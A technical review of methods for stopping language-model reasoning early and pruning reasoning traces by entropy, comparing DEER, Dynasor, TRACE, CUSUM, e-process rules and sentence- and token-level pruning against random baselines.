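The complete DEER method does better than these tests suggest. In Min and colleagues' main experiments, it scored 57.9% on the 7B DeepSeek model, against 58.0% for full reasoning, with 21.5% fewer tokens. DEER checks only at transition words, and after a stop the model can still work on the problem in the answer phase. But its trial answers can use many tokens. On GPQA, DEER used 17% more tokens than full reasoning with the DeepSeek model and about four times as many with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, an NVIDIA model.

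### Why hard problems are most exposed

A stopping rule with a fixed threshold is more likely to stop too soon on a hard problem, because it makes more checks before the model solves it. Suppose each of those checks has an independent 2% chance of finding a confident wrong answer. If the model needs ten checks' worth of reasoning, the chance of stopping too soon is 18%. If it needs 100, the chance is 87%.

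The model also settles on an answer later in the trace when the problem is hard. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* locates the point in each trace where the entropy of the trial answer drops. Across three models, this drop came 30–34% of the way through on easy problems and 52–56% on hard ones. A rule that stops reasoning a third of the way through is therefore often well timed on easy problems but usually too early on hard ones.

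Even when the model has no answer yet, the prompt for a trial answer makes it produce something. Mo, Zhao and Geng tested this in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) by stopping traces at the same points and asking for the answer in two wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. If the model had already settled on a wrong answer, it should have given that answer to both.

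### A stable answer on unfinished reasoning

The most common way to avoid stopping on a single misleading answer is to wait until several trial answers agree. Dynasor (Fu et al., 2024) is the standard example, and other papers also call its rule CertaIndex. In its single-trace version, the model stops when three consecutive trial answers match and none contains a hedging word such as "wait".

Mo and colleagues argue that agreement between trial answers shows only that the current answer has persisted. On one MATH-500 problem, a DeepSeek model gave the trial answer 37 ten times in a row, 64 tokens apart, before it reached the correct answer, 46. Almost all of 1,500 traces from the same model contained three matching answers without a hedge, but the answer at that point was correct only 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% after full reasoning. Two annotators read 134 cases in which the trial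 answers had agreed on a wrong value, and found that the model had settled on that value in only a quarter of them.

Requiring more agreement helps, but it uses up the savings. These are results for the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the model later abandons | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
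| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

With 12 matching answers, 216 stops were on answers that the model would have changed if it had continued. Continuing would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of these cases, replaced one wrong answer with another in 45, and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 16.

Mo and colleagues then searched 3,520 agreement rules against three standards set in advance. The strictest allowed a loss of 1.0 point of accuracy and required savings of at least 10%, and the loosest allowed 3.5 points and required 30%. No rule met any of them. Rules based on the entropy of the distribution of recent answers did about as badly, because that entropy measures the same agreement. Mo and colleagues gave each combination of model, benchmark and random seed the same weight, so six AIME problems counted as much as 100 from MATH-500. When every problem counted equally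 instead, the best safe rule came closer, with savings just under 10%.

DEER met all three standards, losing 0.3 points for savings of 28% at the strictest. To find out why, Mo and colleagues varied what the rule measures and where it checks separately. This table gives the largest saving available for a loss of at most one point:

| | Checks at regular intervals | Checks at DEER's transition words |
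|---|---|---|
| Agreement of trial answers | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence in the trial answer | 13.9% | 28.3% |

Both matter, but what the rule measures matters more. Mo and colleagues did not test the entropy of a trial answer's tokens, but it should behave more like confidence than like agreement, because entropy and confidence are both computed from the model's own probabilities.

### Scoring a window of recent answers

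Li and colleagues combine agreement and entropy in a method called TRACE. It requests a trial answer at each reasoning step and keeps the last $k$ of them. For each answer $a$ in this window, the agreement score is the share of the $k$ steps that produced it. The confidence score is one minus the average token entropy of the trial answer, which they scale to lie between 0 and 1, averaged over the steps that produced $a$. The combined score is

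$$S(a) = \alpha \cdot \text{agreement}(a) + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{confidence}(a)$$

and the model stops when the best answer's score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the window holds four answers and $\alpha$ is 0.5. An answer that appears once with confidence 0.9 scores 0.575. An answer that appears all four times with the same confidence scores 0.95, so a threshold of 0.9 accepts only the persistent answer.

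These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, as accuracy and change in tokens:

| Model | Full reasoning | Dynasor | DEER | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 77.3%, −17% | 76.3%, −26% | 79.3%, −30% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 73.9%, −14% | 73.4%, −21% | 75.7%, −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7% | 79.5%, −13% | 75.6%, −19% | 80.7%, −22% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 62.7% | 61.0%, −11% | 57.9%, −16% | 61.2%, −21% |

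TRACE outperforms both competing methods on every model but loses one to two points of accuracy. It gives the maximum agreement score even to a wrong answer if that answer fills the whole window, so it depends on entropy being high for such answers.

Min and colleagues instead use repetition in the reasoning as their second signal. Their method, PUMA, runs a small text-comparison model that they trained to recognise when a step only restates the previous one. PUMA requests a trial answer only at such steps. It normally stops the model only if the answer's confidence exceeds 0.98 and the next repeated step gives the same answer with about the same confidence. Across five models, it saved 26% of tokens with no average loss of accuracy. Without the repetition check, savings on the 7B DeepSeek model rose from 36% to 46%, but accuracy fell by 4.1 points.

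### Two regions and a change point

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* treats the problem as change-point detection, a branch of statistics for noticing when a stream of noisy measurements has shifted. Factories use it to notice when a machine has gone out of adjustment. Here the stream is predictive entropy. Every 128 tokens the software requests a trial answer and averages its token entropies:

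$$\mathcal{H}_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} H_{i,j}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of tokens in the $i$-th trial answer and $H_{i,j}$ is the entropy at its $j$-th token.

The paper divides each trace into an uncertainty region, where predictive entropy is high and the trial answers vary, and a confidence region, where entropy is low and the answers are stable. In a plot for Qwen3-4B, trial answers are correct less than 20% of the time in the uncertainty region and more than 60% of the time in the confidence region. The measurements follow a distribution $f_0$ before an unknown step $\nu$ and $f_1$ from that step on.

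The evidence for an abrupt switch is weaker than the plot suggests. The researchers aligned 100 traces at the point where each one's entropy fell most sharply, then averaged them. This creates a step in the average curve even if each trace declines gradually with some noise. Their classification of traces also fits poorly with a single switch. Only 36% entered the confidence region and stayed there, while 63% went back into the uncertainty region at least once.

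### The CUSUM rule

To detect the change, the researchers first estimate $f_0$ and $f_1$ as histograms from 100 traces. During generation, they compare how common each entropy measurement is in the two regions. The comparison is a log-likelihood ratio, which can be written as a difference of two logarithms:

$$Z_i = \log f_1(\mathcal{H}_i) - \log f_0(\mathcal{H}_i)$$

A value that is three times as common in the confidence region as in the uncertainty region gives +1.10, and one that is half as common gives −0.69. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up these ratios but never falls below zero:

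$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + Z_i)$$

The model stops when $S_i$ reaches a threshold $h$. Resetting $S_i$ to zero whenever it would become negative prevents a long uncertain stretch from creating a negative total that later evidence would have to offset.

Suppose six steps have ratios of −0.8, 1.0, −0.9, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3, and the threshold is 3:

| Step | Ratio $Z_i$ | Sum $S_i$ |
|---|---|---|
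| 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

CUSUM stops at step 6. A rule that stops at the first positive ratio would stop at step 2, just before the model becomes uncertain again. A rule that requires two positive ratios in a row would stop at step 5.

CUSUM has a bound on false alarms. If the model never leaves the uncertainty region, the rule takes at least $e^h$ steps on average to fire, where $h$ is the threshold. With a threshold of 3, that is about 20 steps, or 2,600 tokens, which is not much protection on a trace of 15,000 tokens. Because the bound is on an average, the rule can also fire much sooner on a particular trace.

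The researchers used thresholds of 35 for a 7B DeepSeek model, 65 for Qwen3-14B and 125 for Qwen3-4B. At 35, the bound implies an average of more than $10^{15}$ steps before a false alarm. Yet on AIME 2025 the rule still lost about 4% of the questions that the DeepSeek model gets right with full reasoning. The bound assumes that the entropy measurements are independent, but successive trial answers come from almost the same text, so a misleading answer tends to recur. The paper cites a theorem that CUSUM-type methods still detect a change when measurements depend on each other, but the theorem doesn't extend the $e^h$ bound to that case. The model can also become confident in a wrong answer, which the bound doesn't count as a false alarm.

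High thresholds also delay the stop. According to the paper's theory, the rule needs about $h$ divided by the average ratio in the confidence region, or 40 to 95 steps. At 128 tokens per step, the model writes another 5,000 to 12,000 tokens after it has become confident. Full traces average 12,000 to 17,000 tokens, so the delay removes most of the possible savings.

### What CUSUM saves

The paper tested three models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. These are averages over the three benchmarks, as accuracy and tokens:

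| Model | No early exit | DEER | Dynasor | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 45.0%, 12,169 | 40.0%, 10,377 | 36.4%, 10,793 | 44.4%, 10,281 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.3%, 17,078 | 72.3%, 16,354 | 70.9%, 16,127 | 73.3%, 16,119 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.7%, 12,196 | 67.1%, 10,944 | 68.8%, 10,905 | 71.5%, 10,838 |
| Average | 64.3%, 13,814 | 59.8%, 12,558 | 58.7%, 12,608 | 63.1%, 12,413 |

The abstract emphasises CUSUM's gains of 3.3 points over DEER and 4.4 over Dynasor. Compared with no early exit, CUSUM loses 1.3 points and saves about 10% of the tokens. The abstract's figure of 11.1% is the saving for Qwen3-14B alone. The averages also include an accuracy of 19.3% for Dynasor with the DeepSeek model on GPQA. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so something probably went wrong in that setup.

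On AIME 2025, most of the saving came from questions the model got wrong. The DeepSeek model used 975 fewer tokens on traces with correct answers and 3,925 fewer on those with wrong answers. Since it gets about 41% of the questions right, wrong answers account for roughly 85% of the tokens saved. This is still useful to someone paying for the tokens, but it is different from trimming padding after a correct solution.

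Another comparison separates traces that switch cleanly between the regions from those that move back and forth. On the traces that moved back and forth, CUSUM lost 1.5 points of accuracy, Dynasor 8.7 and DEER 14.6. This is the strongest support for accumulating evidence, but the table doesn't match the paper's main results. Its accuracies imply that full reasoning solved about 62% of AIME 2025 problems, while the main table gives 41% for the same model.

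CUSUM took 419 seconds per question, compared with 504 for full reasoning, 460 for DEER and 492 for Dynasor. The paper says the test used Qwen3-4B, but the accuracies and token counts are identical to those of the DeepSeek model on AIME 2025. If the times are also from that model, CUSUM used 19% fewer tokens than full reasoning and took 17% less time, so the trial answers added little delay.

The thresholds were less reliable outside mathematics and science. On questions about a program's output, they cut Qwen3-4B's token use by 10% but lowered its accuracy from 90.9% to 86.6%. The paper's main comparisons also omit a fixed cutoff with the same average length, so they don't show how much of the result depends on entropy.

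### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

CUSUM needs traces from which to estimate two histograms, and a threshold chosen for each model. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) try to avoid both by using an e-process, which tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to profit, so large winnings are evidence that it is false.

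The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction $\lambda_t$ of it at every step, and the result $\phi_t$ lies between −1 and 1:

$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1 + \lambda_i\phi_i)$$

The gambler must choose $\lambda_t$ before seeing $\phi_t$. If $\phi_t$ is on average zero or negative given everything so far, wealth can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the rule stops when wealth reaches 10. If each $\phi_t$ is 0.4 and the gambler bets half their wealth each step, wealth grows by 20% per step and passes 10 at step 13.

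Ville's inequality gives a stronger kind of guarantee than the CUSUM bound because it limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole trace, regardless of the trace's length or how often the rule checks. In Lee and colleagues' method, $\phi_t$ is the difference between a signal and its slow-moving average. The signal can be the model's confidence, the entropy of the first answer token (the quantity EAT measures), or stability, which is the number of consecutive identical trial answers, capped at eight and divided by eight. A second e-process tests whether the signal is falling, and the model gives up on the question when this process accumulates enough evidence.

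The hypothesis under test is that the signal doesn't tend to rise above its recent average, regardless of whether the answer is correct. If the model settles on a wrong answer and repeats it, the signal really does rise, so stopping there is not a false alarm under the theorem. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that at most 5% of early answers will be wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend a further calibration step for anyone who needs a strict limit on errors. But their conclusion describes the hypothesis as "stopping is unsafe", which overstates what they prove.

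Entropy does badly here because the gambler wins only while the signal is above its moving average. Lee and colleagues turn entropy $H$ in nats into a signal $1 - H/\log 10$, with a minimum of 0. Suppose entropy has been steady at 0.46 nats, then falls to zero and stays there, so the signal rises from 0.8 to 1. With their settings, the differences from the moving average add up to 19 times the rise, or 3.8. The gambler can bet at most half, so the logarithm of wealth can't exceed 1.9. It must reach 2.3 to stop at $\alpha = 0.1$, so the rule never stops the model, even though the model has become completely certain.

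The experiments show the same weakness. Across 12 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, full reasoning scored 72.6%. With the giving-up rule off and at most 80% of the tokens, the e-process scored 69.0% using stability and 63.6% using entropy. Conformal Thinking, a competing method that uses 50 questions with known answers to set its thresholds, scored 68.3% with entropy. The best e-process beat the best calibrated threshold by at most 2.3 points at any budget up to 80%, so its main advantage is that it needs no calibration questions. A threshold that Conformal Thinking fitted to one model on AIME did noticeably worse on other models and benchmarks.

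### Single signals against a fixed cut

Dong and colleagues, whose trained classifier only slightly outperformed a fixed cut on average, also tested four stopping rules, each based on a single signal computed from trial answers: confidence, entropy, a sudden jump in confidence, or the number of consecutive answers that agree. Each rule had to meet the same 5% limit on lost questions as the classifier, using questions with known answers. The test is strict enough that, with 250 questions, a rule passes only if it loses six or fewer.

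Some of Dong and colleagues' results are below, as the percentage of tokens saved. The single-signal column is for a policy that chooses among all four signals.

| Model and benchmark | Fixed cut | Single signal | Agreement only | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 33.6 | 38.5 | 23.8 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 18.3 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 | 22.9 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 18.8 |
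| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 33.4 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 4.7 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 19.2 |
| Average of all 15 settings | 20.5 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 22.7 |

The single-signal policy saved less than the fixed cut in 13 of the 15 settings. A signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer can meet the 5% limit only with a very strict threshold, which rarely allows an early stop. Trial answers don't explain the smaller savings, because they added at most 7.2% to the reasoning tokens. Testing four signals at once put them at a slight disadvantage, since each had to meet a stricter standard, but agreement tested by itself did no better on average.

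The classifier does better on Qwen3 mathematics because it combines eight features, including the entropy and log-probability of the trial answer, the length of the current run of identical answers, the amount of reasoning so far and the frequency of words such as "wait". An earlier version of the paper covered 18 settings and, according to Mo and colleagues, found that calibrated single signals did best on multiple-choice questions. In the current version, with 15 settings, the fixed cut beats those signals on MMLU-Pro for all four models.

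Nguyen and colleagues tested newer models and got worse results for DEER than Mo and colleagues, who had tried a range of thresholds, but on older models and only on mathematics. On mathematics and science, DEER lost between 3.1 points of accuracy (Gemma 4 E4B) and 11.6 points (Qwen3.5-4B) compared with full reasoning. PUMA lost accuracy on all five models, by 2.5 to 15.1 points, and Dynasor lost 22 points on Qwen3.5-9B. Letting the methods vote on when to stop didn't help much, and scored 74.7% on Qwen3.5-9B against 82.1% for full reasoning.

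They also estimate how much a perfect stopping rule could gain, by giving each question the shortest of 12 token budgets that produces a right answer. On mathematics and science, this raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82.4% to 89.4%. The estimate is too high, because the model gets up to 12 chances to answer correctly, and some of its right answers to multiple-choice questions will be lucky guesses.

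In their data, correct early answers on mathematics usually stayed correct with further reasoning. On MATH-500, later attempts failed 1.6–5.2% of the time after a correct earlier one. The rate was 6–19% on GPQA and reached 21% on a factual benchmark. A rule that stops a little late therefore mainly wastes tokens on mathematics, but it can also reduce accuracy on factual questions.

Calibrating a policy still requires knowing what kind of questions it will face. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a policy on one benchmark and used it on another, it lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 of 44 benchmark pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the losses back under the limit in every pair.

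## Removing low-entropy or high-entropy parts of a finished trace

Stopping rules judge a trace before it is complete. Researchers can instead let the model finish, delete part of the trace and have the model answer from the rest. This saves almost no computation, because the model has already written every token, but it tests whether entropy can identify the parts of a trace that the answer depends on. The shortened traces can also serve as training examples.

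In *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) removed the steps with the lowest entropy, reasoning that predictable text is redundant. Huang and colleagues instead removed the tokens with the highest entropy, on the theory that text the model was uncertain about is aimless exploration. Both groups report that accuracy barely changed.

### Replacing predictable steps with a placeholder

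The method of Li and colleagues works as follows:

1. The model writes a full trace, and the software splits it into steps at the blank lines.
2. The software computes the entropy of each step.
3. It replaces the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy by a special SKIP token.
4. It gives the model the question and the shortened trace, adds the end-of-thinking marker, and the model writes only the final answer.

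The paper defines step entropy in two ways. The algorithm's description sums the token entropies in a step, in bits. Li and colleagues then propose dividing this sum by the number of tokens, because longer steps tend to have higher sums. They do not make clear which version they used in the experiments.

They chose 80% after a test on 50 mathematics problems with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 37 (74%) with its full traces. When the software replaced steps starting from the lowest entropy, accuracy held steady up to 80%. When it replaced random steps, accuracy began to fall at 40%. When it started from the highest entropy, accuracy fell immediately, and beyond 40% it was worse than with no reasoning.

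The comparison counts steps but doesn't account for their length, so it can't show that low-entropy text is more expendable than random text. Li and colleagues estimate that the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy contained only about 40% of the tokens. A random 40% of the steps also contains about 40% of the tokens on average, so accuracy started to fall after roughly the same amount of text was removed in both cases.

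The rule may largely be selecting short steps for removal. On MATH-500, the steps it removed from the same model's traces contained 30% of the tokens, so a removed step was on average about a tenth as long as a kept one. Ranking steps by summed entropy would produce this pattern, because a long step has a large sum even when most of its tokens are predictable.

Li and colleagues then applied the 80% rule to four models. These are the changes in accuracy and the share of thinking tokens removed:

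| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 78.5 → 80.8%, −1% | 88.2 → 88.2%, −30% | 63.3 → 56.7%, −36% | 35.7 → 35.7%, −37% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 82.6 → 84.0%, −2% | 84.4 → 82.2%, −31% | 65.5 → 58.6%, −44% | 58.6 → 51.7%, −40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.5 → 94.4%, −16% | 91.4 → 91.1%, −27% | 79.3 → 81.5%, −45% | 76.9 → 76.0%, −41% |
| QwQ-32B | 94.1 → 93.6%, −18% | 92.4 → 91.8%, −33% | 79.1 → 74.1%, −55% | 66.7 → 65.5%, −43% |

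In the abstract published by ICLR 2026, Li and colleagues say that the pruning causes no significant degradation. That is fair for GSM8K and mostly fair for MATH-500, but on AIME, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on average and by 5 to 7 points in four of the eight cases.

Qwen3-8B probably solved one fewer AIME problem after pruning, although its accuracy rose from 79.3% to 81.5%, the only apparent gain on AIME. With at most 30 problems, these percentages can only be 23 out of 29 and 22 out of 27, so fewer problems seem to have been scored after pruning.

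GSM8K is a weak test of the method. The two DeepSeek models lost only 1–2% of their tokens, so their traces can hardly have changed, and QwQ-32B scored 93.9% with no trace at all, slightly more than with a pruned one. QwQ-32B's results on AIME 2024 are more informative. It scored 79.1% with the full trace, 74.1% with 80% of the steps replaced, 70.4% with 90% replaced and 62.1% with no trace. The remaining steps clearly help, but less than the full trace does.

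A larger run used 130,000 training problems and the 7B DeepSeek model. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.2% on one set and from 48.4% to 47.3% on the other. On samples this large the differences are real, and they amount to roughly 1,600 fewer correct answers in total, although Li and colleagues call the results almost identical. Neither this run nor the benchmark tests included a random baseline.

On two non-mathematics subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, pruned traces came within about a point of full ones or did better. For QwQ-32B, though, removing the entire trace lowered the score by less than two points, so even a poor pruning rule would have lost little.

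### What the entropy bound proves

Li and colleagues justify the rule with a lemma. If $S_j$ is one step, $\bar{S}_j$ is all the other steps and $A$ is the answer, then

$$I(S_j; A \mid \bar{S}_j) \;\le\; H(S_j \mid S_{<j})$$

The left side is the mutual information between the step and the answer, which measures how much the step reduces uncertainty about the answer when every other step is already known. The right side is the entropy of the step given the steps before it. The inequality holds because a step can't carry more information about the answer than its own entropy, and knowing the later steps as well can't raise that entropy on average.

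The lemma is correct, but its entropies are averages over all the traces the model could write, whereas the software measures a single trace. Suppose one step is a single word, "even" with probability 0.99 or "odd" with probability 0.01, and the answer depends on which it is. The entropy is 0.08 bits, so the rule removes the step. In the 1% of traces where the model wrote "odd", the step carried 6.6 bits of information about the answer, and without it the model will probably assume "even".

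The corresponding theorem for several steps bounds the information they carry about the answer by the sum of their entropies, which soon becomes too large to be useful. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it contains at most 10 bits. On AIME 2024, the rule removed about 5,750 tokens per trace from the 7B DeepSeek model. Even if these tokens averaged only 0.05 bits of entropy each, the bound would be about 290 bits. It would fall below 10 bits only if they averaged less than about 0.002 bits.

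A step's entropy divided by its length is no longer an upper bound on the information the step carries about the answer. A 30-token step with a total entropy of 6 bits can carry up to 6 bits about the answer, but its length-normalised entropy is 0.2 bits per token.

The more basic problem is that the lemma doesn't account for computation. If a trace has set up the product 37 × 48, the step "37 × 48 = 1776" has near-zero entropy and adds no information, because the answer follows from the factors. But if that step is removed, the model has to compute the product again, possibly with no room to write out the working.

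In the extreme case, when a model always picks the most likely token, the whole trace is a fixed function of the question. No step then adds information about the answer beyond what the question provides, so the lemma would justify deleting the entire trace. But QwQ-32B lost 17 points on AIME 2024 without its trace.

In the counting problem used earlier to illustrate stopping rules, removing the six lowest-entropy steps from the eight-step trace leaves only the step that works out that the overlap must be subtracted twice and the one that rechecks the method on a smaller range. The counts of 333, 199 and 66 are lost, along with both steps that state the answer, 400. Keeping only the six low-entropy steps would preserve the answer but lose the plan for solving the problem.

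### Training a model to skip

Pruning a finished trace saves no generation time, so Li and colleagues used the pruned traces to teach a model to write shorter ones. In the first stage, they fine-tuned the 7B DeepSeek model on questions paired with pruned traces and answers. They discarded sequences longer than 4,096 tokens, leaving 70,000 of the 130,000 examples. The model's traces on hard problems are much longer than these examples, averaging about 16,000 tokens on AIME.

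The second stage used GRPO on 10,000 of these problems, with 14 responses per question and a reward made of four parts:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +2 |
| At least 80% of steps are SKIP tokens | +1 (+0.5 for 50–80%) |
| More than 100 SKIP tokens | −1 |
| More than 3,500 tokens in total | −1 |

This reward does not use entropy directly. It counts placeholders regardless of what they replace, and it gives a wrong answer with 80% of its steps skipped the same score, 1, as a correct answer that skips nothing and runs past 3,500 tokens.

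The penalties were necessary. With only the first two parts of the reward, the model wrote too many SKIP tokens, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.2% to 51.0%, and its responses became 10% longer. Adding the limit on SKIP tokens raised accuracy back to 85.0%.

| Benchmark | Original model | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5%, 298 tokens | 78.5%, 170 | 79.2%, 168 |
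| MATH-500 | 88.2%, 3,704 | 85.9%, 2,776 | 85.0%, 2,439 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 15,843 | 56.7%, 9,231 | 57.1%, 6,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7%, 18,203 | 30.0%, 11,772 | 33.3%, 10,750 |

The savings were 34–57%, but accuracy fell on every benchmark except GSM8K. Writing SKIP while reasoning is harder than answering from a pruned trace. In a pruned trace, the model did the deleted calculations before they were removed, so later steps can use their results. A model that writes SKIP has to continue without having done the calculation.

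Huang and colleagues retrained three models with this method to compare it with their own. It shortened responses by 20% to 33% on average. Accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.9 points on the two smaller models and fell by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B. Ordinary GRPO, which rewards only correct answers, already shortened responses by 8% to 12%. The method saves tokens, but nobody has compared it with training on traces that skip random steps, a comparison that would show whether entropy matters.

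### Keeping only the predictable tokens

Huang and colleagues ran their filtering experiment before designing their training reward, which penalises entropy in the thinking phase. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B wrote full traces on four mathematics benchmarks. The researchers kept a fixed percentage of the thinking tokens, those with the lowest entropy, and gave the filtered text back to the model to answer from.

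Average accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly when the software kept 80% or 60% of the tokens, but dropped sharply at 40% or less. Huang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens mainly cause excessive exploration and that removing them reduces noise.

The experiment doesn't fully support that explanation. Guan and colleagues found that the tokens with the highest entropy are mainly transition words, which *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls forking tokens because the reasoning can branch there. They deleted these words after the exploration had already happened, so the result shows only that the model can still read the terse text that remains. It doesn't show that the model would have reasoned as well if it had never written the deleted words. The experiment also has no baseline that deletes random tokens, so the model might tolerate losing any 20% of them.

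The two groups disagree less than it seems, because both found that individual low-entropy tokens matter. When Li and colleagues deleted such tokens, using the 14B DeepSeek model, accuracy fell sharply once 20% of the tokens were gone. They took this as a reason to remove whole steps instead, arguing that removing scattered tokens breaks the syntax of steps that matter, while removing a whole step leaves the others intact.

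### Both rules against a random baseline

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* (Candussio, Scalena and colleagues, July 2026) tests both claims in the same way on six models: gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 E4B and 26B, and Qwen3-4B and 14B. The questions came from three years of AIME, a 100-question subset of MATH-500, and 50 questions each from GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). Each model generated eight traces per question, and the researchers discarded traces that did not finish within 16,384 tokens.

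The software ranked the sentences in each trace by mean token entropy and took them in rank order until it reached a token budget of 1% to 90% of the trace. It then put the kept sentences back in their original order, closed the thinking phase, added "Therefore, the answer is" and allowed the model at most 64 tokens to finish. The random baseline kept random sentences up to the same budget. Because every rule keeps the same number of tokens, no rule can gain by choosing short sentences.

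They measured the accuracy with the shortened trace as a share of the accuracy with the full one, and summarised it with the area under the curve over all budgets. An area of 0.93 means that shortened traces kept roughly 93% of the original accuracy on average. "Keep low" corresponds to the approach of Huang and colleagues, and "keep high" to that of Li and colleagues. The table shows the random baseline's area and how far the other two rules fall above or below it:

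| Model | AIME 2025: random | Keep low | Keep high | ZebraLogic: random | Keep low | Keep high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.930 | −0.001 | −0.080 | 0.950 | −0.045 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.932 | +0.011 | −0.064 | 0.951 | −0.043 | −0.001 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.777 | −0.001 | −0.082 | 0.936 | −0.016 | −0.018 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.914 | −0.124 | −0.056 | 0.973 | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.872 | −0.129 | −0.060 | 0.876 | −0.026 | −0.052 |
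| gpt-oss-120b | 0.832 | −0.023 | −0.082 | 0.888 | +0.016 | −0.027 |

Random selection did better in 22 of the 24 comparisons. Keeping low-entropy sentences beat random selection by 0.01 or more in seven of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and keeping high-entropy sentences did so in three. The largest gain was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.14.

Candussio and colleagues overstate this slightly when they write that random pruning dominates for every model and domain. Six of the seven gains for low-entropy sentences come from the two Qwen3 models, and the gains reach 0.07 at the harshest budgets (1–30% of the trace). Huang and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models. These low-entropy gains could still easily be noise, because their confidence intervals treat eight traces of one question as independent and are therefore too narrow.

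On AIME, Li and colleagues' rule of keeping high-entropy sentences did worse than random selection for all six models in all three years.

Random deletion also does surprisingly little harm. On AIME 2025, with at least half of the trace removed, gpt-oss-20b kept 78–90% of its accuracy with random sentences, 60–89% with high-entropy ones and 40–79% with low-entropy ones. So an experiment that removes half of a trace and finds almost no loss gives little evidence about its selection rule unless it also tests random deletion.

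### Numbers in the low-entropy tokens

When the software selected single tokens instead of sentences, low entropy did seem to help. On AIME, keeping the lowest-entropy tokens beat keeping random tokens by 0.32–0.36 for the Qwen3 models, which supports what Huang and colleagues saw on Qwen3, and by 0.27–0.31 for Gemma 4 E4B. The two gpt-oss models showed no advantage or did worse. The paper also lists Gemma 4 26B as benefiting, but its table of token results repeats that model's sentence results for AIME 2025 and 2026, apparently by mistake. On GPQA and ZebraLogic, the advantage mostly disappeared.

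Candussio and colleagues attribute the difference to digits. When the context calls for a number, the model has only ten digits to choose from, and the calculation often leaves only one sensible option. Digits therefore tend to have low entropy, and they make up most of the content of a mathematical trace. A rule that keeps low-entropy tokens will keep the numbers, whether or not low entropy matters in itself.

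A test of this compared the low-entropy rule with two others. One kept only tokens containing digits, and the other kept low-entropy tokens without digits. Both did far worse than the original rule. On a MATH-500 problem whose answer is 27, the original rule kept 10% of the tokens, a jumble of numbers, operators and the variable *n*, and gpt-oss-20b answered correctly. Given only the tokens with digits, the model answered 729, although 27 appeared among them several times. It also answered 729 when given the low-entropy tokens without digits, a string of words like "cube" and "by".

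So digits don't explain everything, since they are unreadable without their operators. Candussio and colleagues dealt with this by restoring the model's original activations, the internal vectors it computes for each token at every layer. They ran the model over the full trace and saved these vectors, then gave it the shortened text and overwrote the vectors at the kept positions with the saved ones. A "7" in the shortened trace then has the same internal representation as it had in the full trace, where the model could tell what the 7 referred to.

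The table gives the smallest share of the tokens that preserved at least 90% of the full accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models:

| Tokens kept | Text only | Original activations restored |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Not reached | 9% |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, without digits | Not reached | 70% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

With the activations restored, digits alone needed less than half as many tokens as the low-entropy rule, and low-entropy tokens other than digits did much worse than random tokens. On GPQA, where answers rarely depend on arithmetic, all the rules did about equally well. These results are good evidence that the low-entropy rule works on mathematics largely because it keeps numbers.

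This is weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that task information is spread across the whole trace. The activations at a late position already reflect everything the model had read up to that point, possibly including the answer. Restoring them shows that a few positions can carry a summary of the trace, but not that the text at other positions is needed. Candussio and colleagues treat the method as a diagnostic tool because it requires the full trace and access to the model's internals, so it can't be used to save computation.

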